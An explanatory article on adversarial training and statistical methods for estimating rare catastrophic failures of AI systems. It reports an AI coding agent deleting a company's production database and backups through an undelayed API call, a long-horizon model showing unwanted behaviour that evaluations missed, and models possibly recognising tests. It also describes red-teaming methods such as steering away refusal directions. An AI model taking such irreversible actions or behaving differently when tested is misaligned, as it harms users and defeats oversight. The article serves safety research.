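# Adversarial training against rare catastrophic failures in AI systems

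## High-stakes failures and the argument for adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. An adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which a system fails. Developers train the system on those inputs, and the adversary then searches for failures in the improved system. The method comes from research on image classifiers. In AI safety, researchers have proposed it mainly as a defence against catastrophic failures, which are errors so serious that developers cannot accept even one. These failures are often so rare that ordinary testing never finds one.

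A robotaxi crash illustrates the problem. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The injuries were critical, and California withdrew the company's permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023).

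On average the cars did well, at least by the company's own figures. Two weeks after the crash Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its record over 5 million miles was better than that of comparable human drivers. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* put the difference at 65% fewer collisions, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. After three weeks of combing through driving data and running simulations, the company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate 5 million miles contain between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average, so the fleet could easily have built up its whole record without meeting one. (The penalties that followed are not a clean measure of how the public weighs a single crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA,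 later announced a consent order over incomplete reports, two of which left out what the car did after the impact.)

### Stakes, averages and worst cases

A catastrophic failure is an output or action bad enough that a single occurrence in deployment is unacceptable. The idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016). *Learning with catastrophes* gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A high-stakes setting is a use of an AI system in which a catastrophic failure is possible. In a low-stakes setting, no single action does much harm, so developers can correct errors by further training.

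Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, weighted by how often they occur, while worst-case performance is how badly it can do on any input it might receive. Christiano scores a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward it earns if none occurs, so extra reward on ordinary inputs cannot make up for a catastrophe. The target is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

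Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used this scheme in an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a classifier had to keep injuries out of machine-written fiction. They define a high-stakes setting by a measure of average-case performance and a notion of catastrophic failure. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, they propose two proxies: the failure rate on examples an adversary has built to make the system fail, and the effort needed to find a new example of this kind.

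Both accounts depend on a judge, the person, model or rule that decides whether an output is a failure. Christiano calls the judge an oracle. It can examine any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, so training can begin before the system is used in the real world. Once the system is running, however, the judge cannot be consulted before each action. Ziegler and colleagues say this is because of cost, since a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely in training and then deploy a system that produces hundreds of millions.

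Christiano wants the judge to count a case as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that it ought to have been able to handle. The condition about the decision matters because the framework assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter under the post pointed out that no such policy would exist if the judge looked only at outcomes and the environment could do anything, since some environment would always produce the bad outcome. Read this way, the goal is to avoid decisions that were knowably catastrophic, which is narrower than avoiding every disaster.

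A human can be the judge for weak systems. A powerful system might take actions that look harmless to a human but are not, so Christiano wants its judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. Building such a judge is a separate research problem. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler divides alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, into two parts, and credits the division to Christiano. The first is getting the training signal right, and the second is getting a system to act on that signal every time, or very nearly, even when nobody is checking. Adversarial training is a proposal for the second part and mostly assumes the first has been solved.

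### The training loop and the min-max objective

Christiano starts from an idealized version of the method. Before each real episode, it searches every possible environment and lets the system act in each. Whenever the judge calls a result catastrophic, the method adds that result to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. If the system is a competent learner, this process must end, because the number of corrections cannot exceed the number needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. Nobody could run this version, however, because the search grows exponentially.

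The practical version replaces exhaustive search with a game between the system and an adversary. The system chooses its actions, while the adversary plays the environment and wins if the judge calls the result catastrophic. When the adversary wins, both receive the episode as training data, with a reward of −1 for the system and +1 for the adversary. When the adversary loses, it gets −1. Both therefore improve. The system goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that if a skilled adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, none will occur in the real world either. In 2016, Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and would not work by itself, but he expected that it could be combined with other techniques.

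The loop has a compact mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small over inputs x from some distribution D:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x)\,]$$

Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the largest loss small, where the adversary may choose any x from an allowed set X:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x \in X}\ L(\theta, x)$$

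Suppose that L is 1 when the system's response to x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average in the upper formula is then simply the failure rate. If one input in a hundred million sets off a catastrophe, the rate is 0.00000001, and training on random inputs will almost never come across anything to correct. The maximum in the lower formula is 1 for as long as a single such input exists anywhere in X. (Real training needs a smoother loss than this, for example a classifier's numerical score, so that the system can improve by small steps.)

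No adversary can cover all of X, so the worst input it finds gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. It may find no failure even when the true maximum is 1. The objective also leaves out usefulness. A filter that blocks everything satisfies it perfectly, so Ziegler and colleagues measured the quality of the filtered stories as well as the failures. Ziegler describes the loss of quality as a measure of the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up for safety.

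In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. It labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Training on such altered images became a standard defence, and most adversarial training research on image classifiers since then has used small changes to existing pictures.

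Restricting adversaries to small changes is practical because a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so nobody has to label it again. The restriction does not suit alignment, because a catastrophic action could follow from any input, including one unlike anything in the training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore let their adversaries write whatever they liked, which meant that people had to judge the results. They also aimed for higher reliability than was usual. Ziegler said in 2022 that robustness on a typical image benchmark might be around 50%, whereas his group wanted reliability on ordinary inputs to reach 99.9%, 99.99% or as much higher as possible.

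### Benign and malign failures

Christiano distinguishes between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and performs badly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or may suit an outside attacker. "Benign" describes the cause of the failure, however much damage results. The Cruise crash was benign in this sense because the software misclassified a collision and was not pursuing any goal that the dragging served. In a malign failure, the system still behaves capably but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

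An incompetent system can be hard to tell apart from one that works against its user. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is incompetence, but the search will find the strategy that exploits the error most, so the system looks like a capable opponent of the person it was supposed to serve.

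The distinction between benign and malign failures affects how much to expect of adversarial training. Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, although he grants that in high-stakes situations they could be as dangerous as human incompetence. He thinks malign failures seem less likely and may be avoidable even in the worst case. He hopes the two kinds can be distinguished sharply enough to make use of the difference, but calls this hope highly speculative. If he is right, a developer can aim for a system that never turns its abilities against the people it works for, even if it still makes mistakes. Experiments so far mostly concern benign failures, such as a classifier that misses an injury, so they provide only indirect evidence about malign ones.

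### The five premises

The case for adversarial training against catastrophic failures comes down to five premises.

1. In some uses of AI systems, the worst case is what matters.
2. The failures that matter can escape any random sample that developers can afford.
3. Deliberate search can find those failures, and a judge can recognise them.
4. Training on the failures found removes failures of that kind.
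5. The benefit extends to failures that the search missed.

Premises 3 and 5 trade off against each other. Christiano's ideal procedure doesn't need premise 5 because its search finds every failure. Real searches miss many failures, and Christiano expects each further one to be harder to find than the last. The weaker the search, the more the argument depends on generalisation. Without premise 5, adversarial training can still repair known faults, but it gives little assurance about unknown ones. Ziegler and colleagues make their claim conditional, saying that the training works if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs.

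### Making high stakes low

There is a good objection even to Premise 1, which looks the easiest to accept. Whether a use is high-stakes depends partly on engineering. If developers make every action reversible and keep retraining on whatever goes wrong, no single error matters much, and good average-case performance is enough.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody then has to anticipate difficult inputs, because when the world changes, the system does badly only until it is retrained, and the total harm stays small.

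The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, supposing the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on new data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned one, should be no more than a constant multiple of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

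Because √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Ignoring the constant, it is ρk/100 after ten thousand decisions and ρk/1,000 after a million. Standard theory guarantees such a bound only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it.

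Everything then depends on ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it. If one decision can destroy everything at stake, the bound is no help. But engineers can often reduce ρ, and a recent accident shows how little work this can take. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, while the same command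 sent through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both, which makes the same mistake far less damaging without retraining the agent.

The reply is that some harm happens before any correction can. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS recovered its database, but only after a 30-hour outage. In the meantime, its customers had lost reservations, and some could find no record of people arriving to pick up their cars. Cruise also found an effective correction, but too late to help the pedestrian. Within a month, its supervised test cars were running software that would have kept the taxi stationary.

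Another problem with the objection is that it still depends on a claim about the worst case. To declare a use low-stakes, someone has to establish that the system can't take any irreversible action. Railway had already decided that deletions should be delayed, but it left one route without a delay, and the agent used that route.

Some actions also prevent later correction. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from humans. Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could cause irrecoverable harm in a small number of actions. A more ordinary example is an answer that helps someone build a weapon, because retraining the model afterwards does not take the answer back.

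The commenter under *Learning with catastrophes* suggested handling the worst case differently, by building a system that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts and supports human correction. The commenter expected such a system to know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. It might, but a system could behave corrigibly on every training input and still fail to do so on some input after deployment, so corrigibility also has to hold in the worst case.

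It is still unclear how many uses premise 1 covers, and robotaxis are arguably not the best example. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports a crash rate for Waymo's taxis 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Someone who only counts injuries could reasonably accept a rare and horrible failure in exchange for that reduction. When Filan asks how low the risk has to go, Ziegler accepts that recoverable failures may be tolerable at some low rate, but says an irrecoverable loss of human control must never happen. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for failures that nobody can undo or outweigh. Where the harm is bounded, the premise depends on what people are prepared to accept, and a delay on the delete command may do more good than any amount of training.

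## Why random tests miss rare failures

Premise 2 is about sample size. In a random-sampling evaluation, developers test a system on inputs from a fixed distribution and count the failures. This finds common faults quickly but provides little evidence about rare ones. Even if Cruise's cars had driven their 5 million miles without such a collision, that would have ruled out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles, a rate at least six times what the company later estimated.

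### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test has no influence on the next. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take surprising luck, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean tests is then the solution of

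$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A system that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests by luck.

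Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean tests. Even at that rate, a billion uses would cause about 1,000 failures, and a billion uses is not many for a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times every day.

A developer who cannot accept even one failure needs a much lower rate. To hold the chance of any failure in a billion uses to 1%, p must satisfy

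$$1-(1-p)^{10^9} = 0.01$$

which gives a p of about 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in 100 billion uses. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 billion clean tests.

Somebody also has to decide whether each output is a failure. If a person needs 30 seconds per output and earns $20 an hour, checking each output costs about 17 cents.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Reading time | Cost |
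|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25,000 hours | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 billion hours | $50 billion |

A large company could pay for the middle row. The last one would occupy 1.25 million people full time for a year.

Evaluations are usually too small to detect rare failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives thousands of examples as a typical size, and proposes extrapolating from them to the rarer failures. If a system's true failure rate is one in a million, an evaluation with 10,000 tests will find no failures 99% of the time. It will also almost always find none in a system a thousand times safer, so a developer who sees no failures cannot tell whether the product will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses or about once.

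These figures assume that no test fails. With a single failure, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million claim needs about 4.7 million tests. If the developer then retrains the system to remove the fault, the earlier tests were run on a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In civil aviation, a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

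Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for very rare failures. Their example, from NASA's Langley Research Center, is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait ten billion hours on average, or 1,141,550 years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. To meet the same standard, a flight-control computer that takes in new data ten times a second would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in a thousand trillion.

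Butler and Finelli also examined whether it helps to repair each fault as it appears, a procedure that resembles adversarial training with random inputs in place of an adversary. In data from one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

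Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. No single such fault matters much, but a system may contain a great many of them.

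Driverless cars have a less demanding target but run into the same difficulty. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three applied to the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

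More informative claims require far more driving. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

The same method is practical for more common failures. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock find that testing against that rate takes 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months. Waymo's good safety record covers 50 million driverless miles, which is plenty for comparing crashes but less than a fifth of what the simplest fatality test requires. So premise 2 holds for some failures and not others, depending on how rare the failure is and how many tests the developer can run.

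When harm requires two safeguards to fail, testing each one separately shows how often both fail together only if their failures are independent. Showing that each fails less than once in 10,000 times takes only 30,000 tests without a failure, and independence would then mean that both fail together less than once in 100 million times. But independence is hard to defend. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs were difficult for every version. Two AI models with similar training data could plausibly share blind spots in the same way. Testing the safeguards together does not help either, because joint failures would be as rare as the failures that random tests already could not measure.

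Computers have become much faster since 1993, making very extensive simulated testing feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but still thought their basic message was right, because with enough tests the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted.

If an automated judge for language models wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it will raise 30 million false alarms in 300 billion tests, and people will have to look at them or find a safe way to ignore them. Missed failures are worse. If the judge misses one failure in ten at random, about 11% more tests will compensate, but if it misses every failure of a certain type, no number of tests will reveal that type.

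### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, while a Bayesian analysis also uses what people knew about the system beforehand. The analysis starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it with each result, so good evidence from elsewhere can replace some of the testing.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no such evidence. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

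$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the probability that it will run for the same number again without failing is one half. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must therefore first see the system run for a billion hours without failing.

The formula works equally well for counts of uses. After a million clean tests, the chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure is about one in a thousand. Raising it to 99% takes 99 billion clean tests, which is a third of the number from the rule of three and no more affordable. (The formula treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this is rather unrealistic.)

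An observer who starts out more confident in a system needs less testing to accept it, but then the acceptance rests mostly on that prior confidence. In another of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers can run it for only a thousand. One observer who would accept the system after a thousand hours without failure had already given it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million, so the test raised that estimate by about four percentage points.

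Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, agree that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but argue that knowledge of a car's design could reduce the number substantially. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few prior beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then assumes the prior least favourable to the car that still fits those beliefs.

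In one comparison, the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires 69 million miles of test driving, far fewer than RAND's 275 million but still a lot. The caution built into the method can also increase the requirement. In an example with 43 deaths during testing, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the approach could make the testing feasible if confidence in the car is already fairly high. Even then, each new version of the software needs some road testing of its own.

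It is less clear what could justify such confidence in a language model. A developer's track record is only weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knows only that a method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last five models had all met a safety standard, the sixth would still have a 1 in 7 chance (about 14%) of failing it. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

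A determined search that found no failures would also be evidence. How much it should count for depends on how good the search was.

### Sampling inputs and sampling outputs

A language model can refuse a query on one occasion and give a harmful answer to the same query on another, because products normally choose each word at random using probabilities the model assigns. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A model's failure rate is the average of this probability over all the queries it receives.

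An average failure rate of one in a million can arise in very different ways. One query in a million might always produce a failure, and then the tester has to find that query because repeating the others is useless. If every query instead fails once in a million attempts, looking for unusual queries doesn't help, and the tester has to repeat ordinary ones. The rule of three covers both cases as long as each test draws a new query and a new answer as real use would. Most evaluations look for varied or difficult queries and take only one or a few answers to each.

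Angell and colleagues measured what testing only one answer per query can miss. They took 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One query asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. For each query, they first collected one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

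The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more sampling, the number of queries that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from 5 to about 232, and the number for Olmo-3-7B rose from 1 to 56. More sampling could also change which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per query it answered more.

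A query counts if even one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so the right-hand column can be high even when almost every answer is a refusal. Mistakes by the judge can also inflate this figure. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of queries would be counted for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

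The experiment also used small open models and single questions without extended reasoning, so its numbers should not be applied to the largest commercial systems. Most of the harmful answers would not count as catastrophic failures, since a mediocre answer about a deceptive email does limited damage. But the experiment does show that one harmless answer to a query is weak evidence about the next 10,000.

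Repeating a query can also miss failures, because its exact wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated how likely each wording was to elicit a harmful answer, using importance sampling, a technique that samples answers from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording, so a tester who repeated it 10,000 times would probably have seen none. In the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

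### When the tests differ from real use

All the arithmetic so far assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs. If they don't, testing on more independent samples will not correct the mismatch.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose failures happen only on very long tasks, which make up a share w of real use and a share v of the tests. After n clean tests, only about vn of them have any bearing on the failure, so the rule of three limits the failure rate on long tasks to 3/(vn). The limit on the overall rate in deployment is then

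$$p \lesssim \frac{w}{v}\cdot\frac{3}{n}$$

If long tasks make up 1% of use but only one test in 100,000, then 3 million clean tests support only the claim that failures on long tasks occur in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. That limit is 1,000 times weaker than the tester thinks. If the tests include no long tasks, they put no limit on how often the system fails at them. Some failures may depend on a condition that testers never think of, or on the model recognising that it is not in a test.

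OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It warns that evaluations for models doing shorter tasks may miss what long-running models do, and says tests should match real deployments in task mix and length.

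OpenAI does not report how many earlier tests it ran or how often the incidents occurred, so readers cannot tell how much the old evaluations failed because the behaviour was rare and how much because they tested the wrong situations. The second explanation fits OpenAI's emphasis on task length. If it is correct, running the old evaluations a thousand times more often would have done little to reveal the behaviour.

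The distribution of queries can also change after release. Someone who finds a query that produces a failure can repeat it or publish it. A failure that would have occurred once in a billion ordinary uses might then occur every day, and testers could not have foreseen this from any sample of earlier traffic.

Developers can get realistic inputs by testing a system in real use. OpenAI recommends limited, monitored deployment with the ability to pause, and Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies for cars. A pilot removes the mismatch between test inputs and real ones, at least for the users and tasks it includes, and it can catch failures that are fairly common or easy to reverse. It is much less useful for catastrophic failures, because the first one the developer observes has already done its harm. Keeping the pilot small reduces that risk, but it also limits how low a failure rate the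 pilot can establish. Even with no failures, 10,000 uses can only show that the rate is below about one in 3,300, which is no better than 10,000 good tests would show.

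## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

The rule of three assumes that testers sample a system's behaviour as it would occur in ordinary use. Testers can instead sample from a situation in which failures are common, then calculate how often they would occur in ordinary use. If this worked well enough, a developer could estimate a failure rate of one in a million without running millions of tests, and premise 2 would be much weaker. Physicists already used such methods in simulations, and since 2024 researchers have adapted several of them to language models.

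### Importance sampling

Consider a single query. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls that answer a failure and 0 if not. The query's elicitation probability p is the total probability of all the failing answers:

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

Now take another model, called the proposal model, which gives answer x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

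$$p=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

This is an average over the proposal model's answers. A tester can therefore sample n answers from the proposal model and estimate p as

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the answer's weight. If the proposal model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000. Weights are easy to calculate for language models, which generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

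Suppose that a model has only three possible answers to a query.

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |

The true value of p is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. In 100 answers from the proposal model, a tester would expect about 60 refusals, 30 copies of A and 10 of B, which gives an estimate of

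$$\frac{30\times0.0002+10\times0.0004}{100}=0.0001$$

Chance variation would typically put this estimate off by about 13%. To match that accuracy with ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 555,000 answers from the original model.

The method can also give badly wrong estimates. Suppose there is another harmful answer, C, which the original model gives once in 10,000 answers and the proposal model only once in 100,000. The true p is now 0.02%. A sample of 100 answers has only a 0.1% chance of including C, so the tester will almost always get an estimate near 0.01%, half the true value, with no sign of a problem. If C does appear, its weight is 10, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, which is 500 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is too low. If the proposal model never gave answer C, even the average would be too low.

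A good proposal model therefore has to fail often and in the same ways as the original. The ideal one would give only the original model's harmful answers, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from this ideal model directly, so testers have to approximate it as closely as they can.

### Steering a model towards failure

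Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by applying activation steering to the model they are testing. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often.

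Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but the answers become less like the ones the original model would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, and by having the steered model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest. Both probabilities in the weight are the same for every token after the opening, so only the opening affects the weight.

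The three remaining settings are the strength of the steering, the amount of blending and the point at which to switch. The researchers generate answers to a tenth of the queries under many combinations of these settings, weight the harmful answers, and choose the combination that makes those answers most probable. They then use the same proposal model for every query in the dataset.

On the StrongREJECT queries, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure.

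Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two. This is encouraging because a constant 20-fold reduction in tests would not be enough for catastrophic failures. A rate of one in 100 billion would still require 15 billion clean tests instead of 300 billion.

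It is hard to tell how well the method works at such low rates. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query and excluded queries for which those samples contained no failures. If p is one in 10,000, that many samples contain one failure on average. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. No feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check that estimate, and the example with answer C shows how an estimate could be much too low without any warning.

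### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from Pernice and Aranguri of MIT and the AI research company Goodfire, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't reweight its answers. It creates a series of models between the less safe version and the original by blending their logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. A setting called α runs from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the original. The tester measures how often the blended models comply with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extends the trend to α = 1.

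In their experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, once the rate was below 50%. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. The rate falls by a factor of ten with each step of 0.1, so the tester can forecast a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for the original model at α = 1 without ever seeing it fail.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, then divided these into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method distinguished the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled answers). It also did better than importance sampling.

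This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are. A method could rank the requests correctly while getting every rate wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison with importance sampling also somewhat favors the new method, because Pernice and Aranguri used the unsafe version itself as the proposal model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights under control.

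The straight line was also observed in only one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If the rate levelled off at one in 10,000 because of some failure unrelated to refusal, a line fitted at higher rates would miss it.

### Spending more samples on promising answers

Testers can also reduce the number of samples they need without using an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once from the original model and pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drop some from the crowded groups, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

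For example, a tester might start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, two look more likely than the rest to end in failure. The tester continues with 50 answers copied from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. The 50 copies share the two answers' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The copies soon diverge because the model chooses later tokens at random. If five of them end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

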